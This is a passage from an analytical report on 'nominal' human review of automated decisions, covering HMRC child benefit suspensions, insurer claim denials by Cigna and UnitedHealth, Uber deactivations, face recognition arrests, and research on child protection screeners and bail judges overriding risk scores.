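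The pilot had both of those faults too. Even with experienced staff and the payroll check, HMRC suspended payments to 1,411 eligible people, 39% of everyone it wrote to. The pilot looked better in an early count. Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* reproduces a government answer that put the number of eligible people at 933 and described nearly three-quarters of those contacted as non-compliant.

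The division is only rough, because the payroll check that HMRC restored in October was simpler than the original and erred in the claimant's favour. HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably made it easier for some ineligible claimants to pass. The pilot looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout looked back five years, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. The longer search could flag a parent for time spent abroad before the child was born. As in Michigan, the fall from 54% to 38% does not measure the effect of a single check.

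HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff opened the enquiries and suspended the payments by hand. Staff opened 219 enquiries in the first week of the rollout, at the beginning of August, and 5,240 in the week of 20 October. They had the authority to leave a payment in place, but they had very little to review when they saw a travel match without the payroll record that might contradict it. In thousands of cases, they lacked the information that would have given them a reason not to suspend the payment.

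The travel data were particularly bad for Northern Ireland, where people can fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and across the land border. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee in September that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there were eligible. That is 90%, compared with about 60% in the rest of the UK. A check of payroll records would have helped employees, but not necessarily the self-employed, who do not appear in them. HMRC has now excluded Northern Ireland residents who leave through Ireland from the exercise, which deals with the faulty rule directly.

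The scheme's early results understated non-compliance, because eligible people tended to prove their eligibility quickly while cases against those who had left took months to close. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported in January that HMRC had found just under 5% non-compliant. By the end of July, according to Marks, the figure was 39%, or about 9,300 people, with about 14,400 confirmed as eligible. The travel data identified people who should not have been receiving child benefit, and HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million.

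The losses of the other 14,400 are less clear. HMRC backdated their payments but could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average. Many had to complete a 73-question form and supply bank statements and letters from schools and doctors. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, less than 25p for each eligible person whose payments it had stopped.

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with the payroll check back at the start and ferry and rail data added. It now gives people at least a month to reply before suspending payments. Slightly more than half of the first 650 or so cases to close involved people who were eligible. HMRC still makes enquiries about eligible people, but it keeps paying those who answer in time.

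## What has nominal review done in insurance, platform work and policing?

HMRC's temporary staff suspended child benefit by hand, with no on-screen guidance on when not to. A person also took the final step in the cases below. A doctor signed each insurance denial, a risk team approved each driver's dismissal, and a police officer made each arrest. There is good evidence that many of these people checked very little, but it is much harder to find out how often a proper check would have changed the result.

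### Cigna's batches of 50

Many US states require a doctor employed by a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators expect these doctors, known as medical directors, to look at the patient's records and use their judgment. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, which insures or administers health plans for 18 million people, had a faster method. Cigna calls it PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

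Cigna's PxDx system handles claims for treatment that a patient has already had. The patient's doctor submits one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and software checks them against a list of procedures accepted for each diagnosis. If the procedure is on the list for that diagnosis, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, who signs denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds, and former employees said the medical directors saw no patient records.

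According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, the work of roughly 180 full-time doctors over those two months. Three medical directors signed at least 264,000 of the denials.

Before PxDx, Cigna had paid many of these claims without looking at them, because rejecting one by hand could cost a few hundred dollars. In a 2014 presentation, the company expected that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had cost $200 to process by hand, the total would have been about $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save. Whereas agencies in Michigan and Australia removed a check that had protected people, Cigna used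 a check that cost almost nothing, which made it profitable to reject claims it used to pay.

The best-documented patient is Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. In 2021 a $350 blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

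His case proves that PxDx produced a wrong denial and that a medical director signed it. It is weaker evidence that the 1.2-second review time caused the harm. The second doctor apparently consulted his records and reached the same answer, so a slower first review by a Cigna doctor might not have helped him, whereas a reviewer from outside the company did.

Cigna (2023) called the coverage a misrepresentation. It said that PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that nobody goes without care because the review takes place after treatment. In a longer statement, Cigna added that:

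- it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx;
- doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, or appeal;
- doctors in its network should not bill the patient for a denied claim;
- the savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans, so medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

The 94% approval rate is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the total, PxDx handled about five million claims in those two months. But a high approval rate does not show that the denials were correct. The point about resubmission matters more, because a clerk can get a claim paid without an appeal by fixing a mistyped code, so some of the 300,000 denials probably lasted only a few weeks.

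Cigna also says that PxDx is neither an algorithm nor artificial intelligence, only software that matches codes. The label makes little difference to a patient with a $350 bill, and the main dispute is over what the medical director does. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports the company's claim that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. The former doctor also described batches of 50. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that doctors reject claims without examining them, but would not answer questions about the time records.

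### Is pressing the button a medical decision?

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because the patients themselves said that doctors used PxDx.

The federal court rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that a plan requiring a medical director's decision does not allow software to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This is about as direct a ruling on nominal review as any American court has given, but it is preliminary, and nobody has yet proved in court what Cigna's doctors did. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

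The same order dismissed every claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so the patients could win without showing that any denial was wrong.

Three of the six patients could not establish that PxDx had handled their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter, and that the company had sent no such letter to these three. The three patients suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence. A patient probably could not get any, because only the insurer knows which process it used.

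In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied wrongdoing. By August 2026 only two of the original plaintiffs remained. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court on 29 October to let them represent everyone affected. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and a parallel case in Connecticut covers the same process. Much better evidence may therefore emerge.

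### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

Families who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 allege that it stopped paying for older patients' care in skilled nursing facilities too soon, using a program's forecasts in place of doctors' judgment. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, uses the program, nH Predict, to forecast the care a patient will need after a hospital stay, when recovery in a facility may take some weeks. If UnitedHealth stops paying while a patient is still there, the patient must leave, or pay the facility and hope to recover the money later.

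According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported before the lawsuit that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the program projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so staff had almost no room to disagree with the forecast if managers applied the goal to each patient. If managers applied it to an average across many patients, staff could extend one stay but would have to shorten another to compensate.

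UnitedHealth says the program is a guide. A spokesperson for its Optum division said that the program tells providers and families what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions rest on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). This distinction between supporting a decision and making one would be more convincing if staff had been free to depart from the forecast, so the reported 1% goal matters more to the dispute than the program's code.

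The federal court in Minnesota seems to have taken a similar view. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how it assessed and paid the staff who make recommendations about post-hospital care. UnitedHealth must also produce records from the internal board that oversees its use of AI, but it does not have to disclose the source code. The court left open the central question in the case, which is whether the program makes coverage decisions.

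The families' remaining claims are for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". One way they measure damages is by the extra premium members paid for a plan that, they argue, did not deliver what it promised. UnitedHealth was still trying to add a defence against this theory in August, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). As in the Cigna case, members could win on this theory without anyone working out which patients should have stayed longer.

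The families allege that the program displaced the doctors and that patients lost care they were entitled to. UnitedHealth disputes the first claim and says the lawsuit has no merit. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Comparing insurers

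In October 2024 a US Senate subcommittee published a staff report, *Refusal of Recovery*, on the three largest insurers in Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The Minnesota court cited this increase when it ordered the release of documents.

The timing fits the families' account, but UnitedHealth introduced a new program, new staff and new procedures within a year of each other. It began using nH Predict in July 2019 and bought naviHealth in May 2020, and the pandemic began between those dates. A rising denial rate also doesn't show that the additional denials were wrong.

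Comparing the three companies is harder still. The Senate staff reported that in 2022 UnitedHealthcare and CVS each refused post-hospital care at about three times their overall denial rate, and Humana at more than 16 times. Humana's higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean it refused a larger share of requests for post-hospital care, because the ratio also depends on a company's overall denial rate. For example, an insurer that refuses 16% of post-hospital requests and 1% of all requests has a ratio of 16, while one that refuses 24% and 8% has a ratio of only 3, despite refusing more of the post-hospital requests it receives.

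State regulators have also surveyed insurers, and 84% of 93 health insurers reported using AI or machine learning in results published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in 2025. The figure covers many uses besides denials, and it does not distinguish insurers whose doctors read every file from those whose doctors sign in batches. Neither source gives the time spent per case, the detail that made the Cigna story so informative.

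Appeals offer another comparison, though a rough one.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna, PxDx | 5% (the company's own forecast) | Not published |
| UnitedHealth, nH Predict | 0.2% (the families' allegation) | About 90% (the families' allegation) |
| All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, fully or partly |

Many accounts of the UnitedHealth case treat the alleged 90% reversal rate on appeal as the error rate for all denials. Even if the allegation is accurate, 10,000 denials would lead to only 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the 9,980 denials that weren't appealed were wrong.

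The low appeal rates reduce what an insurer gains from careful review. A former Cigna executive who was not involved in designing PxDx described the reasoning to ProPublica as denying everything and seeing which claims come back. If 5% of patients appeal and, say, half of them win, the insurer pays 2.5% of the claims it denied. It keeps the rest of the money, whether or not it owed it, unless doctors resubmit the other claims with new codes.

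### Drivers deactivated by Uber

Uber drivers can't work through the app once the company deactivates their accounts. In the cases that reached the Amsterdam courts, Uber had accused drivers of fraud. The drivers asked for an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind a solely automated decision. The court therefore had to determine whether a human had really made the decision before it could order Uber to explain.

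Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* reports that Uber told the BBC it deactivated drivers' accounts only after a manual check. In court, Uber said two employees on a specialist risk team in Kraków had to agree before it permanently deactivated an account. In March 2021, a lower court in Amsterdam accepted that this was human involvement.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. Its ruling on deactivation concerned four drivers (Digital Policy Alert's *Investigation into Uber regarding automated individual decision-making*). The court concluded that the human role had been little more than symbolic, for reasons that had to do with what Uber could show:

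- Uber had no personal contact with the drivers about the accusation, a fact that WageIndicator's *April 2023* includes in its summary of the case.
- Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the risk team's members had.
- Uber had not shown in the individual cases what those employees had weighed up beyond the software's fraud signals.

Uber lost even though it required two people to agree. Two people who see the same fraud signal and never speak to the driver will probably reach the same conclusion. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, treats the ruling as guidance on what genuine human involvement should include. The Platform Work Directive has since required a human to take such decisions, and the court's reasons still suggest what that person would need to do.

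Uber also argued that it could keep the details secret to protect its business. The court rejected this argument, and in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The drivers lost income, and the court found the human role inadequate, but it did not decide whether they had committed fraud. A driver who had cheated would have been entitled to the same explanation, so the rulings do not establish that better review would have kept any of the four at work. The drivers' union says it has seen more than 1,000 cases since 2018 in which drivers claim that Uber wrongly accused them. That figure counts complaints, whether or not they were justified. Uber disputes that software was making the decisions.

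In a separate case in April 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes. The ruling does not prove that the dismissals were wrong, because it was a default judgment, which courts give when the other side does not defend the case, so nobody tested the evidence.

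In both the Dutch and Californian lawsuits, only the company knew what its reviewers had done. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show that its staff had properly considered the cases, while three patients in California lost part of their case because they could not show that Cigna had used PxDx. The outcome of a dispute over nominal review may depend less on what the reviewers did than on which side has to produce the evidence.

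### Face recognition and the second piece of evidence

Police use face recognition when they have an image of a suspect but no name. The software compares the image with a database of photographs, such as mugshots, and returns the faces that look most alike. If the offender is not in the database, the software can still return someone who resembles them. A match is therefore only a lead, and Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* notes that officers need probable cause and corroborating evidence before an arrest.

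Corroboration helps only if it doesn't depend on the same resemblance. Suppose that a match is right with probability p. Further evidence turns up with probability a if the match is right and b if it is wrong. Once the evidence has turned up, the probability that the match is right becomes

p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose the probability that the software's match is right is 60%, an invented figure. A detective puts the matched photograph in a line-up. The witness might pick it 70% of the time if the match is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong, because the software chose someone who looks like the offender. If the witness picks it, the probability rises only to 68%. Phone records might place the suspect at the scene 80% of the time if the match is right and 2% of the time if it is wrong. Starting again from 60%, records that do so raise the probability to 98%. If they place the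 phone elsewhere, the probability falls to 23%, and an innocent person probably avoids arrest.

Porcha Woodruff's arrest in Detroit in February 2023 shows the problem with line-ups. Facial recognition software matched her to an image from a carjacking investigation, and the victim then picked her photograph out of a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she was arrested, and her lawsuit says the woman in the video was visibly not pregnant. In 2024 Detroit settled an earlier wrongful arrest case by agreeing, among other things, not to arrest people because of a match, even one followed by a line-up identification, without independent evidence.

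The broadest evidence comes from a January 2025 *Washington Post* investigation. Reporters examined documents from 23 police departments with detailed records of their face recognition use (Slashdot quotes the passage). Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. One officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" in a report.

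Some of the people arrested may well have been guilty, and a match can be correct without a second piece of evidence. But the Post also identified at least eight people whom police had wrongfully arrested. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) summarises the failures as failing to gather basic information such as alibis and ignoring contradictory evidence, even DNA. One of the eight, Christopher Gatlin, had no apparent ties to the crime scene. He could not pay the $75,000 bond, went to jail, and took more than two years to clear his name.

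The policing cases give stronger proof of harm than the insurance and Uber cases. In each, a match made someone a suspect, and police arrested the wrong person. In several cases, evidence that would have cleared them was available at the time. A detective could have prevented the arrest by checking an alibi first.

The Post's findings show that a written rule requiring corroboration is not enough to prevent uncorroborated arrests, since most of those arrests broke one. The findings do not show whether a rule makes such arrests less likely. If rules were more common in the eight departments without such arrests than in the other 15, that would suggest they help. But the eight might also have followed up their matches for other reasons, such as a supervisor or prosecutor who asked for the evidence.

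Arrests have continued since the investigation. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists several from 2025, including that of Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee in July on a warrant obtained by police in Fargo, North Dakota. The latest it lists is that of Beau Burgess, in Orlando in August. The ACLU campaigns against police use of the technology. A warrant adds a judge, and an arrest in another state adds more officers, but they usually rely on the detective's account. If the detective calls a resemblance an identification, everyone after that may approve the arrest in good faith.

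Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, partly because police often conceal the match. In an earlier investigation, the Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations that used face recognition, and found that police seldom told the people they arrested about it (Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*). A defence lawyer who doesn't know about a match has no reason to ask what else the detective checked. Miami's chief public defender did not know how many of his clients police had identified this way until reporters showed him a list. After seeing the Post's findings, Miami police and prosecutors said they would require clearer disclosure in every case (Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds*).

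## Does more human review make decisions fairer?

Even a reviewer who thinks about every case can make decisions worse, by overruling the software when it was right or by overruling it more readily for some groups than for others. The best evidence comes from child protection and bail in the United States, where people are free to overrule a score and later records give some idea of whether they were right to do so.

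An agency can leave a decision to people, leave it to software, or have people decide using the software's output. Researchers can test whether the software improves people's decisions by comparing people who use it with people who don't. To test whether people improve the software's decisions, they have to compare people using the software with software deciding alone, which agencies hardly ever try. Much of the disagreement in this research comes from studies making different comparisons.

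### Hotline screeners and the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline screeners decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to estimate how likely a child is to enter foster care. It gives most families a score from 1 to 20. The default for the highest scores is an investigation, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval. An investigation is the adverse outcome for the parents, but failing to investigate is the worse mistake when a child is in danger.

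When the tool was new, a technical fault gave it wrong inputs, often a zero in place of the recorded value, so some screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. Causing such errors deliberately for an experiment would have been unethical. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used 11,802 reports to compare the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen.

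Screeners sent an investigator to 66% of the families that the tool marked for investigation by default, and to 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were therefore somewhat more likely to disagree with the tool when it was wrong, but they still sent an investigator to most of the wrongly marked families.

They were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60% of cases where the correct score was higher and in about 30% of the others. Investigators, who do not see the score, then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. This is the most persuasive result in the study, because the investigators formed their view after meeting the family.

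Screeners caught 43% of the wrong default labels (d), but they also set aside up to 34% of the correct ones (f). A high score does not prove that a family needs a visit, because the tool uses only the records, while the screener has also listened to the caller. If the corrected label were always the right answer, the screeners' record would be poor, and overrides would do more harm than good unless a large share of the labels was wrong.

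De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access to other evidence explains much of the result. The screeners could open the county's data system, which still held the correct history, and they had learned to read it before the tool existed. The researchers could not test these explanations, and they ask whether screeners who had never worked without a score would do as well.

### Fairer than what?

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened in Allegheny if the tool had made the decisions alone. Shortly before the paper's presentation, the county told them that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. They re-ran everything in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis*, which gives these shares of children whose families the county investigated, or would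 have investigated:

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The screeners reduced the racial gap by 10.8 points compared with the tool alone, but the gap was hardly different from what it had been in the same office before the tool was introduced.

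The hypothetical tool would investigate the families of about 59% of these children, compared with 47% for the screeners, but this difference probably explains only a little of the tool's larger gap. If the county had investigated only the families with the default label, 27% of the children, the gap would still have been 11.7 points. At the screeners' rate of investigation, the tool's gap would be 15 or 16 points by rough interpolation, still twice the screeners' gap.

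The corrected data also overturned a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the screeners, at 51.0% to 46.5%, which suggested that the screeners had made decisions more equal but less accurate. In the new analysis, the screeners were slightly more accurate, at 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair to the screeners, who were not trying to predict foster care.

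One screener's reasoning suggests that people may have narrowed the gap by disregarding records they considered irrelevant. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes how the screener searched criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents were abusing drugs, and dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant to the present. The tool draws on such records for every family. If Black parents are more likely to have an old conviction, a person who discounts old convictions will reduce the gap without thinking about race.

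The main challenge to this work came in July 2026. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to work unsupervised. They compare screeners with and without the tool, using 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. In a similar comparison, the gap in removals from home shrank by 1.7 points, or about half, though that estimate is less certain.

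The two teams' figures for the period with the tool are similar. Subtracting 3.3 from 10.9 leaves 7.6 points, close to the 7.1 that Stapleton and colleagues found for screeners with the tool. The teams disagree mostly about the years before it. Stapleton and colleagues count children and begin their earlier period in 2015, while Rittenhouse and colleagues count reports and go back to 2010. The Rittenhouse team's yearly estimates also show the overall gap narrowing sharply when the tool was introduced and then widening part of the way back. Two of that team's three members built the tool under contract to the county, which they disclose, and they have an interest in a data analytics company.

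Most of the reported improvement came from the families with the highest scores, for whom an investigation is usually the default. The gap among these families fell by 6.0 points, or 65%. So the treatment of Black and white families became more equal where the county restricted screeners' discretion most. This seems to be partly because the county investigated high-risk white families whom screeners would previously have left alone.

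A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because children in one group may be in more danger than children in the other. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore compared children with the same estimated risk of later maltreatment, using foster care within six months as a proxy for maltreatment. The gap between these children also narrowed, from roughly 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. The share of reports that screeners dismissed and that were followed by foster care within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. However, among the highest-scoring families, the county carried out more investigations that did not lead to foster care. Whether these investigations were a drawback depends on whether the families got any help from them.

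These findings are compatible. Screeners reduced the large difference in how the tool alone would have treated Black and white families, which supports giving them discretion. The tool's default also reduced the smaller difference that already existed in screeners' own decisions, which supports limiting that discretion.

### A trial with random assignment

In a before-and-after study, some other change can look like the effect of a tool. Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided this problem in *Better Together* by running a randomised trial in another US county. The trial covered 4,681 cases, in which teams of about five social workers decided whether to investigate a family. In a randomly chosen part of the cases, the teams could look at a risk score while they decided, and in the rest they had no score. The score did not set a default decision, and the teams were free to ignore it, but they looked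 at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the county investigated about the same number of families. Hospital records are a better measure than foster care, because the agency does not produce them. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large with the score, but these estimates were not statistically significant. Only 4% of the children were Black, so the trial provides much less evidence about race than the Allegheny studies do.

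The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they did not have to search through a family's history and had more time to discuss what had changed, such as who was living in the home. The benefit was largest in complicated cases and in those where the team had said it was unsure.

This is strong evidence that a score can improve people's decisions, but the trial did not randomly assign any families to decisions by the software alone, which would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills therefore estimate statistically how the software would have performed. They conclude that teams with the score would probably have done better than the software alone on both child safety and equality, and that people's judgment protected Hispanic and low-income families in particular from excessive investigation. These conclusions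 depend on the estimation method rather than on the randomisation.

### Judges who overrule the tool

The evidence from bail decisions is much less favourable to human judgment. After an arrest in the US, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies these decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the law lets judges consider only whether the person would miss a court date or be arrested again (together called "misconduct"). Each judge gets a report with risk scores and a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore. Across 37,855 cases, 62 judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

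One cannot simply compare misconduct rates. A lenient judge will see more misconduct because she releases more people, including riskier ones. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

ΔM = misconduct among the people the judge released − misconduct if the tool had released the same share, lowest risk first

If ΔM is above zero, the judge's disagreements with the tool made the decisions less accurate. ΔM is zero for a judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the tool and differs only in wanting to release more of them than its designers did.

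The second term is hard to measure because of the selective labels problem, since nobody knows how the people in jail would have behaved if released. But the court assigns judges to cases roughly at random within each shift, so they all see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers extend the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate how the whole group would have behaved.

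On average ΔM was 2.4 points. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. (The margin of error on the 69% is wide, so "most" is safer than the exact figure. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, with the 90% unchanged.)

This finding is as much about people in jail as about public safety. On average, judges in the study released 83% of defendants. For every 10,000 defendants, an extra 2.4 percentage points of misconduct among those released means about 200 more people who miss court or are arrested again. Because the tool would have jailed the same number of people, it also means that the 1,700 people in jail include about 200 more who would have done neither. The judges chose so poorly that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate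 among those released from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They did not override it more or less often than their colleagues, and they did not differ detectably in experience, sex, race or political party. Former police officers were 25 points less likely to be in the better group. (To have enough judges for this comparison, the researchers drew the line between the groups more generously than at 10%.)

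The important factor seems to be how judges use information that the tool ignores. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. A person's freedom could therefore depend on who had appeared before the same judge earlier, which is the kind of noise that worries critics of human judgment.

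The researchers also compared white and non-white defendants who would have behaved equally well if released. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the tool, so most judges' discretion did not make release more equal. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. In this court, at least, there was no sign that the less accurate judges gave up accuracy to treat people equally.

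The 90% figure may not apply elsewhere. An arrest depends partly on where police patrol, so it is an imperfect measure of behaviour. The judges also had little to add, since they generally decided from the written report before the hearing. The hearing itself lasted less than five minutes, usually with no prosecutor present and only a perfunctory contribution from the defence. Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges were pursuing some other goal, such as preventing only the most serious crimes, but weighting each offence by its cost to society raised the share of underperforming judges only from 90% to 91%.

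### One tool in many counties

Bail judges in Kentucky also receive risk scores, and their uneven use of the scores seems to have widened the gap between Black and white defendants' incarceration rates. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a 2019 working paper by the economist Alex Albright, which found that the gap grew after the state introduced the scores. She argued that this happened because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges in general overrode a low or moderate risk rating more often when the defendant was Black.

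The second reason is a familiar kind of unequal treatment, but the first reason can produce a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants identically. Suppose, using invented figures, the tool recommends release without bail for 1,000 people in each of two counties, and judges follow it 80% of the time in the first county and 40% in the second.

| | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
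|---|---|---|
| First county, 90% white | 720 of 900 | 80 of 100 |
| Second county, 50% white | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Both together | 920 of 1,400 (66%) | 280 of 600 (47%) |

Neither county shows any difference by race, but the two combined show a 19-point difference, which an audit of a single courthouse would miss. The same could happen with any tool that many organisations share, if the careful reviewers work mostly where one group lives or applies.

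Albright's later research shows that judges respond to the form of the advice as well as its content. Judges can be given a prediction of a defendant's risk or a recommendation about what to do. McKay (2025), in *Who decides*, describes how adding recommendations changed bail decisions in Kentucky even though the predictions stayed the same. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. She suggests that a recommendation changes how much a judge risks by making a decision. A judge who releases someone on the tool's advice has a defence if the release goes badly, much as the Polish counsellors were safest when they agreed with the profile.

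A default made treatment more equal in Allegheny, but recommendations did not stop a gap from growing in Kentucky. One likely reason is that the Allegheny screeners worked in a single office and needed a supervisor's approval to override the default. In Kentucky, some judges and counties followed the tool more closely than others.

### When review helps

The child protection workers and the bail judges differed most clearly in what they knew. A screener had heard the caller describe what was happening in the home that week, which no score could include. Most of the judge's information was on the same sheet of paper as the score. Grimon and Mills consider their result consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis of human and AI combinations by Vaccaro and colleagues, because the child protection teams' job gave them an advantage and they understood what went into the score.

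But extra information helps only if reviewers use it well. The bail report included details that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's race, address and precise charges, and most judges used them badly. To test whether the information helped, Angelova and colleagues modelled the release decisions of better and weaker judges using only the facts that the tool also had. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered was useful. The weaker judges did worse than their model and would have made better decisions by considering only the facts the tool had. An employer who wants hiring managers to correct a suitability score should therefore give them something relevant to the job, such as a work sample, and perhaps withhold the applicant's photograph.

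These studies offer only indirect support for the idea that reviewers need feedback, because none of them gave feedback to some reviewers and not to others. Before Allegheny adopted its tool, screeners did not find out what happened to the families they had assessed, except in the rare cases where a child died or nearly died. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the screeners had little opportunity to improve. Among the bail judges, years of experience made no detectable difference to skill, as one would expect if judges never learn which of their overrides were mistakes. However, the study included only 62 judges, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

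The judges' reaction to violent cases suggests that the wrong kind of feedback is harmful. The weaker judges learned from one memorable failure to jail people who posed little risk. They might learn something more useful from a regular summary comparing the tool's predictions with the behaviour of everyone they had released, although it would leave out the people they had jailed.

Public pressure does not ensure fairer decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines judges facing competitive partisan elections. Shortly before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to normal. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The judges were presumably protecting themselves from blame, and some defendants stayed in jail because their cases came up just before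 an election.

The case for a common standard is stronger. After Allegheny introduced the tool, the racial gaps in 29 screeners' decisions became more alike, mainly because the most extreme gaps moved towards the average. In the randomised trial, the score improved equality more when larger teams discussed the case. A team may restrain a member with an unusual view, but the county did not assign workers to teams at random, so larger teams may have differed in other ways. When a shared standard is wrong, the people who follow it also repeat the same mistake, as Michigan's fraud investigators did with wage averaging.

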